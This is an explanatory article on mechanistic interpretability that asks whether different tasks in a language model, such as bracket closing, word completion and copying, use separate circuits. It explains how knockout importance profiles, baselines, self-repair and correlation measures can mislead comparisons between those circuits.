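# Do Different Tasks in a Language Model Use Separate Circuits?

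## What would make two task circuits separate?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network computes its predictions, mostly by studying one behaviour at a time. They pick a narrow task, such as closing an open bracket, and search the network for the circuit behind it. A circuit is a small set of parts, with the connections between them, that supposedly produces the model's behaviour on that task. Researchers name a circuit after the task they used to find it, but its parts may also serve other tasks, and two circuits with different names may be mostly the same parts.

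Whether circuits are separate matters to anyone who wants to edit a model, because removing one ability is safe for the others only if they use different parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that editing methods which change particular weight matrices to alter one fact may disturb other behaviours if the same matrices support many tasks. People who want to understand models would prefer shared circuits, because finding a mechanism is more useful if many tasks use it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes a pessimistic case in which the model handles each task in a different, idiosyncratic way, so that having a circuit for every task would leave researchers no better off than having the model itself.

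### How a transformer predicts the next token

Text enters a model as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2, an early open model, has 50,257 of them). A common word is usually a single token. The tokenizer splits other words into several subwords using statistical criteria, so the pieces may not match units of meaning. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens" (*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, 2025).

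A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes one vector per position through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head and MLP block takes the current vector as input, computes an output and adds it to the vector. Apart from some rescaling, these additions are the only changes to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, since all the layers pass information through it and it does no processing of its own.

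At the end the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, so are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out, in essence, as

$$\text{logits} = \Big(x + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l} m_l\Big)\, W_U$$

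where $x$ is the embedding of the last token, $a_{l,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, $m_l$ the output of the MLP block in layer $l$, and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Each head and each MLP block therefore has its own term in the score of any candidate token. That term covers only the direct contribution. A head in an early layer also changes the input of everything above it, and this indirect effect can easily be the larger one.

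Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token to another. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to blend information from those positions, and writes the result at the current position. An MLP block works on a single position. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to produce intermediate values called neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix.

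In most work on circuits, a component is one attention head or one MLP block. Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 16 layers with eight heads and one MLP block each, which makes 144 components. These units are more convenient than natural. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn that neurons, heads and layers don't always map onto single computations. They found attention computations that span several heads in a four-layer model.

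*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes one of the smallest complete circuits on record. It uses two neurons and one attention head to close a string of code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Both neurons are in the first MLP block. One responds to an opening quote of either kind, and the other takes a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one. The head, in layer 10, uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

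The best-known circuit found in ordinary models is a copying circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose token A appeared earlier in the text, followed immediately by B, and A has just appeared again. The head in the lower layer has already recorded at each position which token came before it, so B's position contains information about A. The head in the higher layer, called the induction head, matches the current A to that record, attends to B, and raises B's score. It needs the first head because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes, B and the later A initially share no information.

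### Three running tasks

Closing a bracket is the example of a punctuation task. Given the prompt `( [ ] ( )`, the model should continue with `)`, since the first bracket is still open. A closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opener, so the model can't simply match the last bracket it received. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, gave Pythia-1B strings like this with four kinds of bracket. At positions where a closer came next, the model's top choice was the correct closer about 60% of the time. Of the errors, 77% were opening brackets, which are often legal there too. Among the four closers alone, the model ranked the right one first at 86% of positions. The choice of score therefore affects how well the model seems to do even this simple task, and may well affect which components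 seem to matter.

Word completion means producing the rest of a word that the tokenizer has split. Given "Modern humans belong to the species Homo sap", the model should continue with "iens". This is easy to confuse with detokenization, in which both pieces of a word are already in the text and the model joins them into one meaning. Busigin and Pinter (2026) study detokenization in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by feeding models artificially split words such as "ta" + "ble", and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes "subjoiner" heads in early layers that gather the pieces at the word's last token. In word completion, the model has to predict a missing piece, and it may or may not use the same heads to do so.

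Copying means continuing A B C … A B with C. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the model should continue with "sat". But "sat" is a reasonable guess after "The cat" even without copying. Olsson and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on repeated sequences of random tokens. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses natural text but counts a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

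The other two tasks need the same care. If "sapiens" has already occurred in the passage, an induction head can supply "iens" by copying, and it can supply a closing bracket the same way in a repeated line of code. An experimenter who doesn't rule out copying will find shared components and learn little from them. Even a model with only 16 heads and no MLP blocks handled punctuation partly by copying and partly by other means. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) identified two induction heads in that model, and the one more useful for code was also more involved in copying patterns full of punctuation and special characters. Two other heads, from a group that mostly stores common token sequences, helped to match brackets.

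Baker and colleagues come closest to comparing the three tasks, with categories that include word parts, word ends, induction patterns and closing brackets. They measure how heads respond to shifts in the training data, but not the effect of removing a head. No published study seems to have run the full set of knockout, correlation and probing measurements on exactly these three tasks.

### Four ways two circuits can be related

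Two circuits can be separate only if a model can have separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input. If it did, they argue, nobody could divide it into functional units. If their assumption holds, two task circuits could be related in any of four ways.

Two task circuits could be separate in the sense that they share no components. Merullo and colleagues mention a pair in GPT-2 Small that comes close. One circuit handles "greater than" comparisons, the other picks out the recipient in sentences like "Robert gave a ring to", and they share essentially no attention heads. That finding doesn't cover MLP blocks, which is a large gap.

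Two task circuits could share a common core, with a few extra components for each task. The bracket circuit that Ji and colleagues report in Pythia-1B makes this look likely. Of its 26 components, nine encode the incoming token (all eight heads of the first layer and its MLP block) and three shape the final prediction. Word completion probably needs those twelve as well. The other fourteen are much more likely to be specific to brackets. Eight keep track of which brackets are open, five fetch the type of bracket required, and one maps that type to a closer. Ji and colleagues didn't test the circuit on other tasks, so this division is a guess based on the components' roles.

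Two task circuits could consist of the same components running the same mechanism. For example, a single routine that finds the unmatched opening mark and makes the matching closing mark more likely would close both brackets and quotation marks. "Bracket circuit" and "quote circuit" would then be two names for the same circuit.

Two circuits could also consist of the same components doing different work for each task. This is possible because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a component can write different information along different directions. Ji and colleagues removed only the directions that carry the record of open brackets from the output of the components that write it, and accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. The rest of what those components write could serve another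 task. Some units in the sparse model's quotation-mark circuit also didn't keep a single meaning across ordinary text.

A component can also help one task and hurt another while doing the same thing in both. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes a head that always promotes exactly two closing parentheses, which helps when the code needs two and hurts when it needs three or four.

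Three measurements give evidence about which relation holds. All of them use knockouts, which replace a component's output with an uninformative value such as zero or an average. The first is the correlation between two tasks' importance profiles, where a profile lists how much performance a task loses when each component is knocked out individually. The second, cross-task knockout, removes one task's whole circuit and measures the damage to another task. The third, cross-task faithfulness, keeps one task's circuit, knocks out everything else, and measures how much of the model's performance on the other task remains.

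| Relation between the circuits | Profile correlation | Cross-task knockout | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint components | Near zero | Little damage | Low |
| Common core plus a few task-specific components | Positive, clearly below one | Heavy damage, nearly all of it from losing the core | Partial at best |
| Same components, same mechanism | Near one | As much damage as losing the task's own circuit | High |
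| Same components, different work | High, perhaps below one | As much damage as losing the task's own circuit | High if whole components stay in; lower if only one task's connections do |

Some arithmetic gives the first column a scale. Take a model with $n = 144$ components and two circuits of ten, and suppose that every component in a circuit matters equally and every other component not at all. With $m$ components in common and $p = 10/144$, the correlation between the two profiles is

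$$r = \frac{m/n - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The correlation is about −0.07 for disjoint circuits, 0.57 for circuits that share six components, and exactly 1 for circuits that share all ten. Real profiles are graded and noisy, so their correlations won't match these values exactly, and a correlation of 0.57 could equally come from identical circuits measured badly.

Interpreting the core that two tasks share also requires comparing it with the components an unrelated task uses. Li and Subramani object that earlier work took common components as a sign of a common algorithm, when the components may be ones that every task needs. In the models they tested, circuits built from heads and MLP blocks were mostly not specific to their tasks. If bracket closing and copying both depend on the same components as addition, that isn't evidence of a special link between brackets and copying.

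The bottom two rows of the table are nearly the same, but the difference matters a lot to anyone editing the model. If one mechanism serves both tasks, any edit to it will affect both. If the same components do different work for each task, an edit to the right directions inside them might remove one ability and leave the other intact, even though knocking out the whole components destroys both. None of the three measurements can reliably distinguish these cases when applied to whole heads or MLP blocks. Distinguishing them requires examining what the components write to the residual stream on each task.

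## How is a component's importance to a task measured by knockout?

A component's importance to a task is the average rise in the model's loss on that task when a baseline value replaces the component's output. For component $c$ and task $t$,

$$I_t(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_t}\big[\,L(M_{c\leftarrow b}(x)) - L(M(x))\,\big]$$

where $D_t$ is a set of prompts for the task, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_{c\leftarrow b}(x)$ is the prediction with baseline value $b$ in place of $c$'s output, and $L$ is the loss. The loss is usually the negative log-probability of the correct next token. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), instead measure how far the altered model's predictions move from the intact model's, whether those were right or wrong. The choice matters for bracket closing, where Pythia-1B's top choice is the correct closer only about 60% of the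 time. A component that causes many of the mistakes counts as harmful on the usual definition and as important on theirs.

To build a profile, a researcher runs the intact model on every prompt and records the losses. She then replaces the output of one component, runs the prompts again, and averages the difference in loss. She restores that component and repeats the process for each of the others. Pythia-1B has 144 components, so its profile takes 145 runs over the data and contains 144 numbers. Each score includes the component's direct contribution to the logits and its indirect effects, including any change in what later components do.

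### What to put in the component's place

Zero knockout sets the component's output to zero. Mean knockout replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resampled knockout replaces it with the output on another prompt chosen at random. Counterfactual knockout uses the output on a partner prompt that matches the original except in the detail that determines the correct answer. Li and Janson add optimal knockout, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that gives the lowest loss.

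Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement value can hurt a model's performance. It can remove information about the prompt, which they call deletion, or insert wrong information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a head's output signals that a square bracket is open. If the replacement signals a curly bracket instead, the model may assign high probability to a closing curly bracket, which hurts performance more than just removing the information about bracket type.

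The optimal constant keeps spoofing to a minimum. Like zero, mean and resampled values, it doesn't depend on the current prompt, so all four delete the same information. Let $g(b)$ be the average loss with the constant $b$ in place. The average of $g$ over any random choice of $b$ can't be lower than the minimum of $g$, so the other three can't do less damage than the optimal constant. Any extra damage they do must be spoofing.

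Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Their counterfactual prompts have different names.

| Knockout | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | Optimal knockout's damage as a share of this one's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
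| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zeroing its output did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the optimal constant, so most of a typical zero-knockout score on this task came from spoofing.

That is a good argument for using optimal knockout on a single task, but a weaker one for using it to compare tasks. The best constant for a head on bracket closing will differ from the best constant for the same head on copying, so the two profiles come from different interventions. The constant also preserves anything the component writes on every prompt of the task. Mean knockout does the same if the researcher averages over the task's own prompts, but not if she averages over general text, so the term "mean knockout" is incomplete without saying what was averaged over.

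Li and Subramani found much less disagreement between baselines. When they knocked out whole circuits, the accuracy drops under zero and mean knockout correlated at 0.97 across pairs of tasks. But a circuit is a group of components, and removing a large enough group will break a task whatever replaces it. The correlation of 0.590 in the table is for single-component knockouts, which are what a profile consists of.

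### The baseline decides what two tasks seem to share

Zeroing the first layer's components, which encode the incoming tokens, should hurt bracket closing, word completion and copying. Two zero-knockout profiles will therefore peak at the same components even if the tasks have nothing else in common. Counterfactual knockout mostly avoids this overlap. Both prompts in a pair are English, or both are code, and both call for the same kind of answer, so components that process these shared features produce nearly the same output on each. Swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing, so these components score near zero.

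The same cancellation can hide parts of the circuit itself. For example, suppose the copying prompt is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with the answer "sat". The lower head of the induction pair records, at the position after the first "cat", that "cat" came before. If the partner prompt is "The cat ran on the mat. The cat", the head writes the same record in both prompts, so its score is about zero. If the partner is "The dog sat on the mat. The cat", the record differs, so the swap breaks the match and the same head scores high, even though the model hasn't changed.

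In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) compared two kinds of knockout on factual recall in GPT-2 Small. They divided the model into 24 blocks, one attention block and one MLP block per layer, and at the last token either zeroed a block's output or replaced it with the block's output on a partner prompt. The first MLP block ranked ninth by zeroing and first on their swap-based measure. Replacing its output on "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with its output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved the correct answer from first place to 95th. Its swap score was 0.214 when the partner prompt had a different subject and relation, but 0.081 when the relation (such as being owned by) was the same. For the attention block in layer 9, sharing the subject mattered more, lowering the score from 0.067 to 0.014.

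A counterfactual score therefore measures a component's importance relative to what the partner prompt changes. Zeroing the component is a different test, not just a more severe one. Zero or mean knockout is closer to showing what would happen if the component were deleted. Finding which components distinguish a square bracket from a round one requires matched prompts.

Conclusions about specialization can depend on the type of knockout. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one band of inputs did slightly better on that band than on others under resampled knockout, a statistically significant advantage in every model. The advantage disappeared under zero knockout, and in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B it reversed. It wasn't significant in any model under mean knockout, but that result is hard to interpret for the larger models because the core shared by all the circuits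 had almost stopped working.

### Self-repair and redundancy

In the IOI task, three attention heads called name movers write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) knocked out all three, and the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads made up most of the loss. Their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and when the researchers froze them at their normal outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57. Knocking out the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

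A toy case shows what this does to a profile. Suppose either of two heads can supply the answer, and the loss rises by 1 only if both are gone. Each head scores 0 alone, though the pair scores 1. Now suppose the task needs both heads, as copying needs both heads of an induction pair. Each scores 1 alone, and the pair still scores 1. The difference

$$I(\{a,b\}) - I(a) - I(b)$$

is $+1$ for the redundant heads and $-1$ for the heads that depend on each other. A profile contains only the single-component terms, so a redundant head and a useless head look the same in it.

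Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen for any score that uses only one-component-at-a-time information from the intact model. It nearly happens in GPT-2 Small, where ranking heads by single knockouts placed a real backup above a random other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their method first knocks out a chosen set of primary heads, then ranks every other head by how much its effect has grown. It reached 94%, but it works less well where nobody has already mapped the circuit. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, some of them on induction heads, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. A researcher also has to know which heads to remove first.

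Redundancy strongly affects knockout scores for copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports mean knockouts of the five heads with the strongest induction attention in each model. The loss ranged from 63.7% of the gain from copying in one model to 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. In Pythia-2.8B, knocking out a "community" of 443 connected heads out of 1,024 destroyed 97.1% of the gain, while knocking out 443 heads outside it destroyed 2.9%. Single-head knockout scores for copying in a large model could therefore be near zero even for the heads that do the copying. If bracket closing has less redundancy, a head that serves both tasks will score high on brackets and near zero on copying, and the two tasks will look more separate than they are.

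The amount of redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in Pythia-14M that help interpret ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, knocking out both heads damaged the layer's representations much more than knocking out either alone. By the end of training, knocking out one did nearly as much damage as knocking out both.

Researchers disagree about what the repairing components are doing. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the effect, and set those core neurons to a graded series of values. The contribution of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line,

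$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda = 1$ is the core neuron's normal value, $\lambda = -1$ is its value on the opposite statement, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is what they call a counterweight: it pulls against the core's signal all the time, and when the signal weakens the pull weakens with it. Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a positive slope. A component that switched on only after a failure would produce a flat line and then a bend.

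Their scale also shows why zero is a strange baseline. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, so setting the neuron to zero puts it at $\lambda = -2$, well beyond its value for the false statement. If the two values were 6 and 5, zero would be at $\lambda = -11$. A researcher who zeroes the neuron on both pairs and averages the results is therefore combining two very different interventions.

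The straight line fits well, but Ahmad and colleagues chose their units by looking for words about truth and falsity in the units' outputs, and they studied one task at one token position. Their check on IOI helps somewhat, since seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The backup heads contribute 0.57 in the intact model, which suggests that "dormant" is too strong a word for them.

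*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten of the heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one at a time. As more were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression, in which heads lower the score of a token the model would otherwise repeat, weakened almost to zero, as if it had been offsetting the retrieval heads. But cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce the backup response, so at least part of that response must depend on an indirect path.

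### Negative scores and unequal scales

If a component hurts a task, removing it lowers the loss, so its importance is negative. Copy-suppression heads, for example, will often have negative importance for copying. Some researchers rank components by absolute importance, which would count a head as common to two tasks even if it helps one and hurts the other. Setting negative scores to zero would instead remove the head from the profile of the task it hurts. It's better to keep the signs when comparing tasks.

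Loss also exaggerates importance on tasks where the model is unsure. Suppose only two continuations are plausible and the right one leads by a margin of $m$ logits, so that the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. If a head contributes two logits to the margin on each of two tasks, knocking it out raises the loss by 0.04 on a task where the margin is 5 and by 1.00 on a task where the margin is 1. The head looks 24 times as important on the second task, though its contribution to the margin is the same. Dividing each profile by its total won't correct this if the margin varies from prompt to prompt, so it helps to compute the change in logit margin as well.

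Accuracy has the opposite fault, since it misses any change too small to alter the top choice. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that in Qwen-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, knocking out 21 heads together changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, knocking out any one head was not enough to change them. The single knockouts still moved the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. A profile based on accuracy would have found PaliGemma's head but missed most of the 21 in Qwen-VL.

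### Scoring all the heads together

Knocking out every possible group of heads isn't feasible, because even 16 heads give 65,536 groups. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead fit a score for every head at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, keep the model's weights fixed, and adjust all the gates together to make the correct text more likely. A gate near 1 could mean that the task needs the head, or only that nothing pushed the gate down. So they fit the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once towards 0 ($G^-$).

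A head is facilitating if its gate stays high even under pressure to close, and its score is $G^-$. A head is interfering if its gate stays low even under pressure to open, and its score is $1 - G^+$. A head is irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure in both directions, and its score is $G^+(1 - G^-)$. This gives negative effects their own category. Because the method fits all the gates together, it can also detect heads that matter only when another head's gate is closed.

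Redundancy still affects the results. If either of two heads can do the task, the pressure towards 0 will close one and leave the other open, and which one closes may depend on the random starting point. Nam and colleagues ran ten random seeds on four Llama 3 models, and their results look consistent with this. On syntax questions in the 1-billion-parameter model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one run and 1.2% in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. They conclude that a model contains many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task.

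Two runs of this method on the *same* task may produce different sets of important heads, which makes it harder to compare tasks. A difference between bracket closing and copying is meaningful only if it's larger than the difference between two runs on bracket closing. The method also covers only attention heads, and it still has the spoofing problem because closing a gate amounts to a partial zero knockout.

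### Task data that mix two abilities

A profile is an average over prompts, so it mixes whatever abilities the prompts call on. In word completion the usual contaminant is copying, as when "sapiens" has already appeared in the passage. Let $q$ be the fraction of prompts on which the model copies the ending. The measured profile is then

$$I_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)\,I_{\text{completion}} + q\,I_{\text{copying}}$$

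Suppose the true profiles for completion and copying have equal spread and are uncorrelated. If a fraction $q$ of the prompts is contaminated, the measured completion profile will still correlate with the copying profile at $q/\sqrt{(1-q)^2+q^2}$. The correlation is 0.24 when 20% of the prompts are contaminated, 0.39 at 30%, and 0.71 at 50%. An experimenter could easily mistake this correlation for a shared circuit.

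Contamination can also make an important component look unimportant. If completion and copying would both give "iens" on a prompt, the model may use both. Knocking out a component of one then does little harm because the other still works.

A simple filter catches most prompts that can be solved by copying. It discards a prompt if the correct answer follows any earlier occurrence of the prompt's last token. This removes prompts ending in "sap" where an earlier "sap" was followed by "iens", and bracket prompts such as `[ ] [`, where copying gives the correct `]`. The prompt `( [ ]` passes, because `]` hasn't occurred before. For word completion, it's safer to discard any passage in which the whole word appears earlier, in any spelling or tokenization, because induction heads don't always need an exact match. Common phrases are a separate problem. After "Homo", a model may be recalling the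 name of a species rather than completing a word, so the set should contain many words in contexts that don't reveal them.

Repeated sequences of random tokens work well as copying prompts if the researcher leaves out brackets and word pieces that commonly occur together. Prompt lengths should also match across tasks, because a head that attends to distant tokens will matter more on long prompts whatever the task.

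Completion prompts should be filtered only by their text. Induction heads might take part in ordinary word completion, and discarding the prompts on which they matter would remove the evidence of this.

Partner prompts can also make tasks appear to share more components than they do. Li and Subramani used three multiple-choice tasks and made the partner prompt for each by reordering the answer options. Reordering changes the job of components that select the correct answer's letter, but those that work out its content do much the same job in both prompts. The scores for all three tasks therefore probably lean towards letter selection, which is the part the tasks are most likely to have in common.

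### Gradient shortcuts

Li and Subramani didn't use real knockouts to find their circuits. At the level of single neurons their models have between 229,376 and 350,208 units, and one run per unit would cost too much. They used gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in each unit's value from a corrupted partner prompt. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in the component's output by the slope of the score with respect to that output:

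$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt, $a_c(x')$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $L$ now stands for the log-probability of the correct answer. One backward pass gives every component's slope. The estimate fails when the slope is close to zero at the original prompt but a large change in the component's output would change $L$ a lot.

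Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces that problem by averaging the slope over several points (five here) on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the product but changes how the slope is propagated back through the network. It treats attention weights and normalization factors as constants, and it halves the slope where an MLP block multiplies two signals.

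Both methods are supposed to approximate the same kind of swap, but their scores on the same example had a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36. Changing the scoring method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For circuits of equal size, that means the two methods' circuits share about 37% of their components, while the two tasks' circuits share about 72%.

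Some of this may come from where each method measures the slope. If two heads are redundant, the slope for each is zero in the intact model but nonzero at the corrupted prompt, where neither head carries the answer. Li and Subramani's version of RelP uses the slope at the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages slopes along the line between the original and corrupted prompts. The methods also tend to select different kinds of component. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, and circuits made almost entirely of the same model's MLP blocks are bound to overlap.

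Gradient scores from the intact model are at best slightly better than single knockouts at finding backups. In Gong and colleagues' test on IOI, single knockouts ranked a backup above a random other head 60% of the time, compared with 58% for EAP-IG and 67% for the best gradient score.

For a few hundred heads and MLP blocks, real knockouts take so little compute that there's little reason to rely on gradients. For neurons, gradients may be the only option. In that case, it's useful to know how much the two methods disagree on a single task, because a difference between two tasks that is smaller than this disagreement is weak evidence of separate circuits.

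## What does a correlation between two importance profiles show?

A high correlation between two importance profiles shows that the components that matter most to one task tend to matter most to the other. It doesn't show that the tasks share a specialized circuit, because the correlation will also be high if both tasks depend on a few components that every task needs. A low correlation is just as hard to interpret, since noisy scores can produce one even if the two circuits are identical.

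### Four measures of agreement

Let $x_c$ and $y_c$ be the importance of component $c$ to the two tasks, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the averages over all components. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_c (x_c-\bar{x})(y_c-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_c (x_c-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_c (y_c-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation mostly reflects how well the two profiles agree on the few largest scores, because a component far above average on both tasks adds much more to the numerator than any other component.

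Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then applies Pearson's formula, so the gap between first and second place counts as much as the gap between 101st and 102nd. Kendall's correlation is the share of component pairs that the two tasks rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Both rank correlations give unimportant components as much weight as important ones.

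Top-$k$ overlap uses only the $k$ highest-scoring components for each task and divides the number on both lists by the number on at least one. It ignores the order within each list and depends on the choice of $k$.

These measures can disagree completely. In the invented example below, MLP0 is the MLP block of the first layer, A to E are attention heads, and the numbers are importance scores.

| Task | MLP0 | A | B | C | D | E |
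|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Copying | 4.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Punctuation relies on heads A and B, copying relies on C and D, and performance on both tasks collapses without MLP0. The last column below leaves out MLP0 and, to match the size of Pythia-1B, adds 138 components that score exactly zero on both tasks.

| Measure | All six | Without MLP0 | Without MLP0, plus 138 zeros |
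|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.97 | −0.73 | 0.08 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | −0.79 | 0.31 |
| Kendall | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.31 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

MLP0 accounts for 84% of the numerator in the Pearson correlation of 0.97. The five heads account for the rest, but only because MLP0 raises the average score to 0.83, which puts every head below average on both tasks. Each head's two deviations from the average are then negative, so their product adds to the numerator. Without MLP0, the average falls to 0.2 and the correlation becomes negative.

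The −0.73 is also misleading. It suggests that the tasks avoid each other's heads only because almost every head on the list matters to one task or the other. When the list also includes the components that matter to neither, Pearson's correlation is close to zero, which more fairly describes two circuits with almost nothing in common.

The Spearman correlation of 0.31 is fragile for a different reason. Head B scores only 0.1 on copying, but that ranks it above 140 components tied at zero. Real scores are never exactly zero. If tiny random errors break the ties, the expected Spearman correlation falls to about 0.02, even though no score has changed meaningfully.

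Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran into this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, when they compared gradient shortcuts with real counterfactual knockouts. They scored the 32,491 edges (connections between components) in GPT-2 Small on six tasks. Scores from EAP-IG, one of the gradient shortcuts, had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the knockout scores on every task, and a simpler gradient method always had a lower one, but the simpler method did better when they used Kendall's rank correlation instead.

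They considered Kendall's correlation flawed for this purpose because most edges barely matter. The circuits they wanted contained 1–2% of the edges, so in at least about 96% of the pairs that Kendall's correlation compares, neither edge belongs to the circuit. When they looked only at the top $n$ edges, EAP-IG agreed better with the knockouts, but only up to about $n = 50$. They compared two methods on the same task, but irrelevant components would affect a comparison of two tasks in the same way.

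Restricting a correlation to the important components isn't a complete solution. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) compares two measures of similarity between attention heads. Spearman correlations between the measures were 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads in GPT-2 Small, but −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure.

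Some of that drop comes from the selection itself. A pair with a low score on one measure makes the list only if it scores high on the other, which lowers the correlation. The same thing happens when a researcher keeps every component that is important to at least one of two tasks. Top-$k$ overlap avoids this problem if she compares it with the overlap expected by chance.

### The general factor

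MLP0 in the example represents what several tasks have in common without being related. A simple model splits the importance of component $c$ to task $t$ into a general and a specific part:

$$I_t(c) = \lambda_t\, g(c) + s_t(c)$$

Here $g(c)$ is the general factor, $\lambda_t$ is how strongly task $t$ depends on it, and $s_t(c)$ is the remaining importance, which is specific to the task. Whether punctuation and copying have separate circuits depends mainly on how their specific parts are related, but the raw correlation also includes the general factor.

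A raw correlation can come from a common mechanism, as researchers sometimes infer, or from heads that are active on almost any input. *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads* (2026) reports high Spearman correlations between head activation scores on four datasets in Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, with about 30 heads highly active on all four. It attributes the correlations to a shared mechanism for retrieving information. This may be right, but testing a task that needs no retrieval would help to separate the two explanations.

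Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, used gradient scores to rank the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B on each of 14 tasks, including question answering and commonsense reasoning. The Spearman correlation between rankings was positive for every pair of tasks, with $p < 0.01$. With so many heads, even a correlation of 0.04 would reach that significance level if the heads were independent.

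Each task's ranking also correlated with a ranking based on the average of all 14 tasks, but that average includes the task itself. Even 14 uncorrelated profiles with equal spread would each have a Pearson correlation of $1/\sqrt{14}$, or about 0.27, with their average. The importance scores also ignore sign, which can make the tasks look more alike.

#### Leaving out common components

The simplest remedy is to drop the components that every task needs and correlate the rest. For Pythia-1B, the obvious candidates are the nine components of the first layer. A researcher should choose which components to drop using tasks other than the two she is comparing. Otherwise, when comparing punctuation and copying, she may drop components that only those two tasks share.

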